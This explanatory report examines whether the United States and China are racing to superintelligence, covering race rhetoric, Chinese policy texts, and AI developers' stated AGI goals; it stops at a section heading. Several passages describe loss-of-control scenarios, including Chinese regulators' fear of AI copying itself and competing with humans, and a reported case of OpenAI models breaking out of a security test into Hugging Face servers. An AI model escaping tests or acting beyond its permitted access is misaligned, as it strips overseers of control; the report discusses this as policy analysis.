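# Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence? The evidence, the interests behind the claim, and its effect on existential risk

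## What the race claim says and where it came from

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, and many American officials, company heads and commentators describe the two countries as racing to build a machine far more intelligent than people. This claim usually comes with a policy argument. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) gives the version he often hears: America must slow down AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not slow down, so America cannot either. Many of the people who make this argument to Thompson first tell him that they are not experts on China.

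The argument accepts the danger in its first step, and nothing in it shows that carrying on is safe. It depends mostly on the step that America cannot slow down alone, which in turn depends on the race claim. The race claim is that the United States and China are each trying to build superintelligence first, because the first to have it will dominate the other. If the race claim is false, America might lose sales or prestige by slowing down, but it would not lose everything, and its government could weigh that loss against the danger.

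### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The threshold is vague. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most competent humans and notes that a few researchers think AI has already reached it.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in virtually every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so an American official who uses the phrase may not mean ASI.

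Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage is arguably visible already, because AI agents now do a crucial part of the programming in AI development. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability that recursive self-improvement would drive, as better AI designs better AI. In fuller versions of the idea, AI also designs better chips and the means to mass-produce them. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

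A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his description of advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use milder words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority".

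Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. It could happen suddenly, with a system that had seemed cooperative, or gradually, as people hand more and more economic and political functions to AI systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The existential risk that people in this debate fear most is loss of control over a superintelligence, but a great-power war or an unshakable tyranny might also qualify.

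*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first builder of superintelligence overpowers everyone else; in the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes its builders' control; and in the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without upending the balance of power. The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree on whether its operators can keep control. The race claim belongs to the dominance doctrine and so assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will also control it.

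### Four assertions in one

The race claim combines four assertions. Some of them can be true while others are false, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

| Part | What it asserts | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Both countries are trying to build superintelligence | Chinese state documents, developers' statements, spending, diplomacy |
| Closeness | They are near enough to each other for the order of arrival to be in doubt | Measurements of money, chips and model capability |
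| Decisiveness | Whoever arrives first can dominate the other | Strategic analysis, the history of earlier weapons |
| Cost of slowing | A country that slows down therefore hands victory to its rival | Formal models, games and surveys, past races, companies' safety decisions, diplomacy |

Lobbying records bear on all four indirectly, since they show who has a reason to overstate or understate them.

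Whether China is aiming for superintelligence depends largely on who counts as "China", since a company can want superintelligence while its government wants better factories. Thompson reports that several experts long insisted that neither the Chinese government nor Chinese laboratories were spending significant money on machines smarter than human experts, but that this certainty has weakened as more Chinese developers declare AGI their goal. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

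People who say the race is both close and decisive seldom mention the tension between the two claims. In a December 2025 letter quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang placed China behind the United States, "but not by years". If that is right, Wang reasoned, Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American superintelligence closely, and the United States would lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. Both claims can be true only if an intelligence explosion is very fast. Amadori and colleagues reason that AI research done by AI would then widen the gap with every cycle, turning even a small lead into one that nobody could close. The claim that a close race is also decisive therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, which facts about China cannot settle.

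Opinion is divided on whether winning the race would be decisive. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, treats AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that a superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear state.

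How much a country loses by slowing down depends partly on whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Sheehan, despite his doubts about decisiveness, accepts that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke (2025) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but races if it expects the other to race, because racing endangers the racer too, through war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. This matters for Thompson's syllogism, because in a trust dilemma the truth of "China will not slow down" depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise holds that a country's own conduct affects how likely its adversary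 is to race. It adds that the winner would still face several catastrophic risks, even if its AGI did what its makers wanted.

### Four contests under one word

Much of the evidence people offer for the race claim is about other contests. In his slides for *AGI* (2019), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, distinguished a race to AGI from competition over national strategies, research talent, business applications, emerging markets, and military uses. Four contests matter for testing the race claim: those between companies, for economic adoption, for military applications, and for superintelligence itself.

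Companies compete for customers, researchers and capital. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) counts around five serious contestants, "perhaps just two—at most a dozen", and treats their race as separate from the one between the superpowers. The two races can still affect each other. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* in The Irish Times (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that rivalry with China largely explains why Washington leaves its companies' race unregulated. Company executives have also used their own competition to argue for national rivalry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate, truthfully, that Facebook had Chinese competitors under different rules. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he then argued that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind",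 with "we" now meaning the country rather than the company.

Economic adoption is a contest over who puts AI to use most widely and who sells it to everyone else. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares it to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country would export its chips and models to gain market share, but restrict them if it expected a war fought with AI. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal for Chinese research and industry to lead the world in AI by 2030. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

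Armed forces also compete in AI, although "race" describes their competition less well than it seems to. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, opened *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with the sentence "There is no AI arms race", but he granted that military competition in AI carries real dangers. Industry also uses security arguments in business disputes. American technology companies' defences against hackers do matter to national security. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* reports that in 2021 a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook used that point to oppose antitrust bills that would have limited those companies' mergers and market power.

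The last contest, superintelligence, is the only one that the race claim is strictly about. Here the borrowing goes the other way, because people apply the extreme stakes of superintelligence to AI of every kind. A superintelligence that could disable another country's nuclear weapons would, almost by definition, put that country at its owner's mercy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Sheehan's paraphrase, has concluded from this that if America loses "AI" to China, it is all over. But a country can lose at selling chatbots or setting technical standards without anyone having built a superintelligence.

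### How the phrase spread

American talk of an AI race with China is about ten years old. In March 2016 a Google program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, before an audience of more than 280 million, most of them in China. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the match gave China an "artificial intelligence fever". *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reports that a Google search for "AI arms race" produced fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018.

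Most of that growth came after the Chinese plan of July 2017. That same year, Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre described this view as common in the world's capitals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, forecast that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. But in July 2025, AI Frontiers estimated that the leading open Chinese models were still roughly half a year behind the best American ones.

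In these years, talk of a race was mostly about industry and defence. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, which in 2021 called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed that October, the same leaders opened a privately funded successor. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2023 that the race had gone from a sporadic talking point to an institutional position.

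In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Transformer reports that three ideas then became popular together in Washington's policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting dominance. With those ideas added, an industrial and military rivalry became the race claim in its present form. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for it in a widely read essay, and a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. (Transformer's history rests largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and he is a long-standing critic of race talk. Its dates are easy to check; its judgements about motive need more care.)

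Under President Trump, officials kept using the phrase but changed its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That definition is about exports and would make sense even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly described a race for "global dominance". By September 2026 officials were again talking about the larger stakes, and Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could refer to any of the four contests.

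### The warning of 2018

People objected to the phrase almost as soon as it came into use. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page conference paper written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that the rhetoric of a race is itself dangerous. They separated three cases. In the first, people talk of a race that nobody is running, and the talk makes cooperation and careful deliberation harder and may start a real one. In the second, the race is real, and competitors cut corners on safety and governance or drift towards conflict. In the third, somebody wins, and one group gains a great deal of power.

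The original part of the argument is the case of rhetoric without a race, in which the race claim could do harm even though it is false. Others soon took up the idea. Thilo Hagendorff argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. Scharre applied the idea to armed forces, which may skimp on testing because they believe a rival is ahead. A collection of essays from Cambridge University renewed the warning in June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors thought the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

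In 2018 this argument rested on reasoning about incentives, without any measurements. It also has no bearing on whether the race claim is true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambitions. If a rival really is racing, keeping quiet about it also does harm. Whether that harm is greater than the harm of saying so depends on how people and governments behave once they believe they are in a race.

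## Official documents: what the Chinese state says it wants from AI

The race claim attributes an aim to the Chinese state, which publishes its aims at length in five-year plans, cabinet policies, leaders' speeches and Party journals. AGI appears in these texts occasionally, usually as a research topic, and superintelligence appears mainly as a danger. Most of the targets that officials have to meet concern the use of AI in factories, public services and government offices. Analysts disagree about how much this proves, partly because some of the texts carry far more authority than others.

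### How analysts read the texts

The five-year plan ranks highest. The national legislature approves it after the Communist Party's Central Committee has settled its broad outline, and since 2006 planners have marked numerical targets as either binding or expected. State Council policies rank below the plan. They include "opinions", which set priorities for ministries and provinces without having the force of law. The ministries and provinces then write their own implementation plans. An official whose promotion depends on such targets has good reason both to pursue them and to overstate progress.

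Xi Jinping's speeches seldom set numerical targets. Analysts read them for changes in priorities, because lower officials and editors soon repeat the new phrases. They read *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, in a similar way. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, says *Qiushi* interprets and transmits Party policy.

One phrase from 2026 illustrates the method. On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was a "thousand-li horse", a steed of legendary speed, which should run both fast and steadily. Two days later *Let the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, added that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. A month after that Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026), researchers at a provincial centre for the study of Xi's thought,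 used almost the same words in *Let the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Fast and Steady*, published in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. They also wrote that AI worldwide was becoming "winner takes all", so that a country one step behind could lose the initiative. The horse metaphor is the official line, but the "winner takes all" claim has no counterpart in the *Qiushi* commentary, so an analyst would give it less weight until somebody more senior repeated it.

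Essays by individual scholars are the least authoritative statements of policy. In June 2026 the editors of *Red Flag Manuscript*, a magazine from the same publisher as *Qiushi*, offered three essays on AI for readers' "reference", a common way for editors to keep some distance from the views they publish. Such essays still matter because scholars supply many of the ideas that later become policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this point in response to the habit of attributing every Chinese decision to Xi.

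Translation also makes these documents harder to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about AI *anquan* may refer to a model that escapes its developers' control, a foreign hacker or a threat to the Party. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the usual term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot.

### Plans and targets

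Americans who cite Chinese policy as evidence of a race usually point to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017 with deadlines running to 2030. In August 2025 the State Council issued a second major text, an opinion on the "AI Plus" initiative, with deadlines running to 2035.

| Deadline | 2017 plan | 2025 "AI Plus" opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | |
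| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading; over 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Over 70% uptake of new AI devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; the world's main centre of AI innovation; over 1 trillion yuan | Over 90% uptake |
| 2035 | | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

The 2017 plan is openly competitive, and Xi has called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, according to CCTV News's *AI Is Flourishing* (2026). The plan's goal of leading the world concerns research, industry and applications. The State Council included general AI as a topic for basic research, in a passage about mathematical models and theories, and set no date for building it.

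Chinese officials report that the country has already passed the plan's financial target. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity of AI Development* (Sui Jigang, 2026) puts the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above the 1 trillion yuan that the 2017 plan set as its target for 2030. If officials still count the same things, China met the target five years early, without building superintelligence or needing to.

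Sui, who studies innovation policy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, traces AI Plus back to 2015, when the State Council listed AI among the tasks of an "Internet Plus" programme for bringing the internet into traditional industries. China Brief (2025) also presents the AI Plus schemes as the product of years of experimentation. The 2025 opinion covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, but sets no target for AGI or superintelligence. Its main numerical targets are the uptake rates. The State Council did not make clear what they are percentages of, which gives local officials some latitude in meeting them.

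The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, continues the same policy to 2030. *Red Flag Manuscript*'s *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026) quotes the plan's general statement on AI and digital technology, which lists China's strengths as abundant data, a complete industrial system and a wide range of places to apply AI, and calls for "deepening and expanding" AI Plus to produce a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. That statement does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan also makes "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world, a target industry. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee reserved the phrase "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies in which China depends on foreigners. Chips are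 useful for superintelligence, but China makes cars and phones under American export controls and would want them anyway.

### Xi on human control

Xi has spoken about AI since at least 2014, when he advised China's leading scientists to assess the new technology and plan for it without delay. In October 2018 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. At another session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance, an "application-oriented" approach, and AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction.

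Xi's warnings about AI grew stronger in 2026. On 8 July he told a gathering of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), interpreted this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". State television's account of the gathering emphasised historic opportunity instead. Nine days later, at the conference in Shanghai, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". A commentary on the speech by the state news agency Xinhua, *Let AI Keep Improving the Well-being of All Humanity* (2026), says AI should be a "trusted tool" of human beings.

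Chinese regulators had used stronger words before him. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the first step in this scenario. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the aim was to prevent risks to human survival. Some of this has reached working rules. The May 2026 guidelines for AI agents require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

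These official texts therefore present superintelligence as an accident to prevent. Such frameworks and guidelines are weaker than a plan, and a developer can satisfy the rules on agents while building increasingly capable ones. But the rules show that the officials who wrote them take loss of control seriously enough to give companies work to do about it.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who heads China's main intelligence agency, published an essay on AI's dangers in a government outlet. He warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he also warned that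 AI could pose an immediate risk to political stability and to the Communist Party's hold on power.

Chen wrote in a week when American researchers were publicly warning that AI could exterminate humanity, and Beijing dismissed much of that as "fearmongering". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the Chinese leadership's more immediate fear is AI helping people to tear society apart. That fear is unsurprising in a minister whose job is to protect the Party. Chen's essay can support either side of the argument about racing, because an official who fears that AI will weaken the Party has a reason to hold it back, while one who fears American models has a reason to want Chinese models that are as good.

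The second warning, which was closer to the American debate, appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that people had not intended, to the point of endangering humanity's existence. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

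The strength of the language in *Qiushi* depends partly on the meaning of 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). Chinese writers usually translate "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), using the word for a bomb going off. *Baofa* is the word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and journalists also use it for any fast growth. CCTV News used it in July 2026 for the growth of Chinese AI companies and products during 2025, and one of the *Red Flag Manuscript* essayists used it for the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Some Chinese readers therefore take the phrase in *Qiushi* to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself.

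However the noun is translated, the rest of the warning describes the loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI pursues its own goals and endangers human survival. The mention of a sudden jump in intelligence was not new either, since the regulators had described one fourteen months earlier. The translation matters most for whether *Qiushi* was endorsing the theory of recursive self-improvement, but the phrase alone is not enough to establish that.

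Others read the article as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. They can point out that it does not call for slowing down. Nor did an earlier essay on *Qiushi*'s website, published in July, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Slips Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026). It described how OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control completely, noted that Hinton's colleague Yann LeCun disagrees, and judged that more and more people regard the risk as real. But the essay ruled out refusing to develop AI, and blamed the incident on America's light regulation.

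Sheehan's reading is compatible with the cautious one. He is discussing how prominent the warning is, while the sceptics are discussing its effect on policy, and an idea can become respectable in the Party press well before any official has to act on it. If Chinese leaders come to believe in an intelligence explosion, they will have a new reason for caution, but they may also come to fear even a small American lead.

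### Diffusion and control

Many specialists infer from this record that the Chinese state wants to spread AI through its economy and keep it under political control, and that superintelligence is not its goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the case for diffusion. In that account Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on winning users around the world and on building AI into physical products, while American companies pour money into the pursuit of AGI. Chinese policy pushes the same way, through AI Plus, a companion programme for manufacturing and the choice of embodied AI as a target industry. (Several Chinese company heads do say that they are building AGI.)

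The achievements that officials boast about fit this account, because they belong to the races for AI adoption and industry. Sui lists more than 35,000 factories that have reached the basic grade of "smart" manufacturing and 15 that have reached the top one. CCTV News celebrates a street in Shenzhen with over a hundred AI applications, including robots that sort shop orders and robot dogs that deliver them. It also says that China accounts for 60 per cent of the world's AI patents and eight of the ten highest-ranked open models.

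In the *Red Flag Manuscript* essays, Yang Jianlei offers a philosophical justification for the policy, writing that humanity really wants AI to extend human abilities and society's will, not to become a second kind of mind. In Marxist terms, AI is a new tool of production. Yang also argues that the contest is moving from the size of models to their use in industry, where China is strong, and that scarce chips should push Chinese engineers away from the Western habit of piling up computing power. Yang still wants China to go "from following to leading." This is one scholar's view, but it shows that a writer in the Party press can be ambitious about AI without wanting superintelligence.

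Other writers emphasise the Chinese state's need for control. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that an authoritarian state's need to control a vast, fast-modernising society has shaped Chinese AI, and that talk of a "race" hides this. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, keeps the word "race" but calls it inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A party that tolerates no rival centre of power has an obvious reason not to build a machine it might be unable to command. Chinese newspapers have aired that worry. In the *People's Daily*'s *Why Is the World Watching Superintelligence?* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with one of the paper's commentators. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the interview to foreign readers under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

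Beijing's policy on chip imports is better evidence for the diffusion reading than any of these texts. Brookings reports that after Washington eased its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. The limits make more sense if China's leaders expect a long industrial contest and see dependence on American suppliers as the main danger.

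### The case against taking the documents at face value

According to Brookings, Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and applications partly because export controls and smaller budgets keep them from matching American computing power. If these limits explain the policy, a government with more chips might want something else. The diffusion reading would then describe current policy accurately but be unreliable as a forecast for 2030.

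The texts also contain more about AGI than the main targets suggest. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) and to the prevention of risks. The phrase may have meant no more than systems like ChatGPT. Local governments were less ambiguous, or at least more willing to use the term. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote AGI the following month, and since 2020 it has backed a research institute with AGI in its name. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The fund covers AI in general, but money for chips and large models helps companies pursuing AGI as much as those improving factory software. A state can therefore finance work towards AGI without having adopted it as a national goal.

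Sceptics of the diffusion reading can also point out that states do not publish all their goals. China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, but the five-year plan that the legislature adopted that July did not list one as a goal. Outsiders also have trouble finding out about unpublished goals. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal, writes that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949.

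Priorities can also change quickly. Xi defended the "zero-COVID" policy at the Party Congress in October 2022, and by early December his government had abandoned most of it. Concern about losing control of AI spread from a regulator's framework to Xi's speeches and the Party's theory journal in just over two years, and enthusiasm for superintelligence might spread as fast. Sheehan (2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. If Chinese leaders came to think that an American superintelligence was close, they might well put competition ahead of safety. They have noticed the change of vocabulary in Washington. When Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the new term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch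 from AI*, 2026).

The weakest of these arguments is that China may have a secret programme, because that possibility would fit any set of documents and so gets no support from these. The city of Beijing does support AGI, but that is far from a national drive to build superintelligence before America does. The most serious argument is that China's priorities may change. This gives Americans a reason to keep watching, and perhaps to avoid frightening China into a race, but it does not mean the two countries are racing now.

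### What documents can reveal about intentions

Public documents are good evidence of what a government asks its own officials to do. China has millions of officials, so it has to write down any goal that needs the cooperation of ministries, provinces and state companies. According to these documents, the Chinese state wants AI in wide use by 2030, Chinese technology that foreigners cannot cut off, and world leadership in research and industry. None of the documents discussed here makes superintelligence a goal or says that the first country to build it will dominate the other, so it is wrong to say that China has announced a race to superintelligence.

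The documents are much weaker evidence of what Xi privately believes, or of what he would do if an American company seemed about to build superintelligence. They also don't show how much freedom the state will give Chinese companies with larger ambitions. A plan to spread AI through industry neither forbids companies from pursuing superintelligence nor gives them the means to do so. A serious attempt would need so many chips and researchers, and so much electricity, that it would be difficult to hide.

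## Developers' own words: who says they are building AGI or superintelligence

Several Chinese companies now say that they are building AGI, and the head of Alibaba has described a route to superintelligence, though China's leaders have not ordered anyone to build it. The leading American developers made such statements earlier and tend to expect results sooner. Most of these speakers want something from their listeners, often money, so it matters when and where they spoke.

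| Company | Occasion | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman's blog, January 2025 | Superintelligence, beyond AGI |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei at Davos, January 2026 | AI that produces the next generation of AI |
| Google DeepMind | Founding aim, 2010 | To "solve intelligence" |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg's public letter, July 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng to investors, May 2026 (leaked) | AGI, built with the help of AI |
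| Alibaba | Eddie Wu's conference speech, September 2025 | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Memo from its founder, Tang Jie | AGI, partly through models that train themselves |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, by April 2025 | AGI |
| Tencent | Earnings call and model release, August 2026 | Leading models, useful products, early self-improvement |
| ByteDance | Descriptions of its research | AGI, with simulated worlds as one route |

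### The American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most specific plans. Zilan Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Altman wants fully automated AI to build its own successor in 2028. In January 2026, Amodei described a similar loop in which models that are good enough at coding and research produce the next generation of models, speeding up progress. He expected AI to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months.

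In his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that people would direct a superintelligence towards their own goals, and he contrasted this with rivals who want to automate all valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google to get the resources for his research. According to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Hassabis grew disappointed with his loss of control and left Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery and the effects of AGI on society.

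### DeepSeek and the leaked meeting

In April 2023 Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", according to a Fortune profile of Liang (2025). The fund set up DeepSeek a month later.

Liang gave his fullest account of his aims in private, when he spent four hours answering investors' questions online in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But other reporting supports the central point. Before the leak, Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round days after the remarks spread.

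In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own researchers. Each model should help them build the next one faster, which he considers the quickest route to AGI, though he says people still have to work alongside the AI. He thinks the missing piece is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, and he admits that nobody has found a method that works. Once somebody does, he thinks general intelligence will follow easily. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he expects progress to become "non-linear" as AI speeds up AI research. He sees no limit yet to how much language models can improve, and he thinks AI can go beyond what humans know, as a Go program did when it played a move no human had seen.

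Liang's commitment to AGI is more believable here than it would be in a conference speech, even though a founder raising money has every reason to talk like this. He himself put up 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) that DeepSeek raised, according to Sinocism (2026), which published a bilingual transcript. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products last year because it put so little effort into them. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which a founder would be unlikely to say for publicity. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

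### Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance

In February 2025, Eddie Wu called AGI Alibaba's "primary objective" (Fortune, 2025). He went further on 24 September, when he described three stages of AI development in a speech at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. In the first, AI learns from text written by humans. In the second, which he thought had begun, AI uses tools and writes software to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, AI improves itself and surpasses humans. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the full text of the speech in English.

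The third stage requires AI to have raw data from the physical world, because most of what it has now is human summary. Wu gave the example of a carmaker that plans next year's model from customer surveys, and said an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a better one. The stage also requires models to learn to build their own training systems and upgrade their own designs. After that, Wu said, progress would accelerate beyond imagination. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), written by an audience member, calls the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. According to Zhang (2025), Wu described the path from AGI to superintelligence again that November at a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen.

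Wu tied the vision to spending of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, with more to follow, and to a tenfold rise in the energy use of Alibaba's data centres between 2022 and 2032. But Alibaba had announced the 380 billion yuan months before the speech, as spending on cloud and AI hardware that would earn it money even if superintelligence never came. Alibaba also sells computing power, and customers who believe in superintelligence will want a lot of it.

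Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, sounds more urgent. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes his memo: "Anything short of the summit is failure." Tang wants AI that can manage long engineering projects, and teams of AI agents that debate and check each other's work. He also wants fully self-training models that create new knowledge by playing against one another, much as Go programs improved by playing themselves. The memo includes safety constraints that grow stronger as the models do.

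Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". ByteDance has said less, but Qian reports that the company regards world models, which simulate how an environment responds to actions, as one pathway to AGI.

Tencent has moved furthest in 2026. In June its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, answered critics of its slow start by saying "AI is a long-term game" (Zheng and Liao, *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'*). On 29 August (date confirmed in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*), the company released a model that had worked on its own development. Tencent says the model proposed changes to training methods and data, ran the experiments and learned from the results, which established "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The model also raised the throughput of the system that runs it by 31.8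 per cent. That is a real engineering gain, but Tencent gave no figure for how much the loop had sped up the research itself.

### A slow road through robots, or a fast one through code

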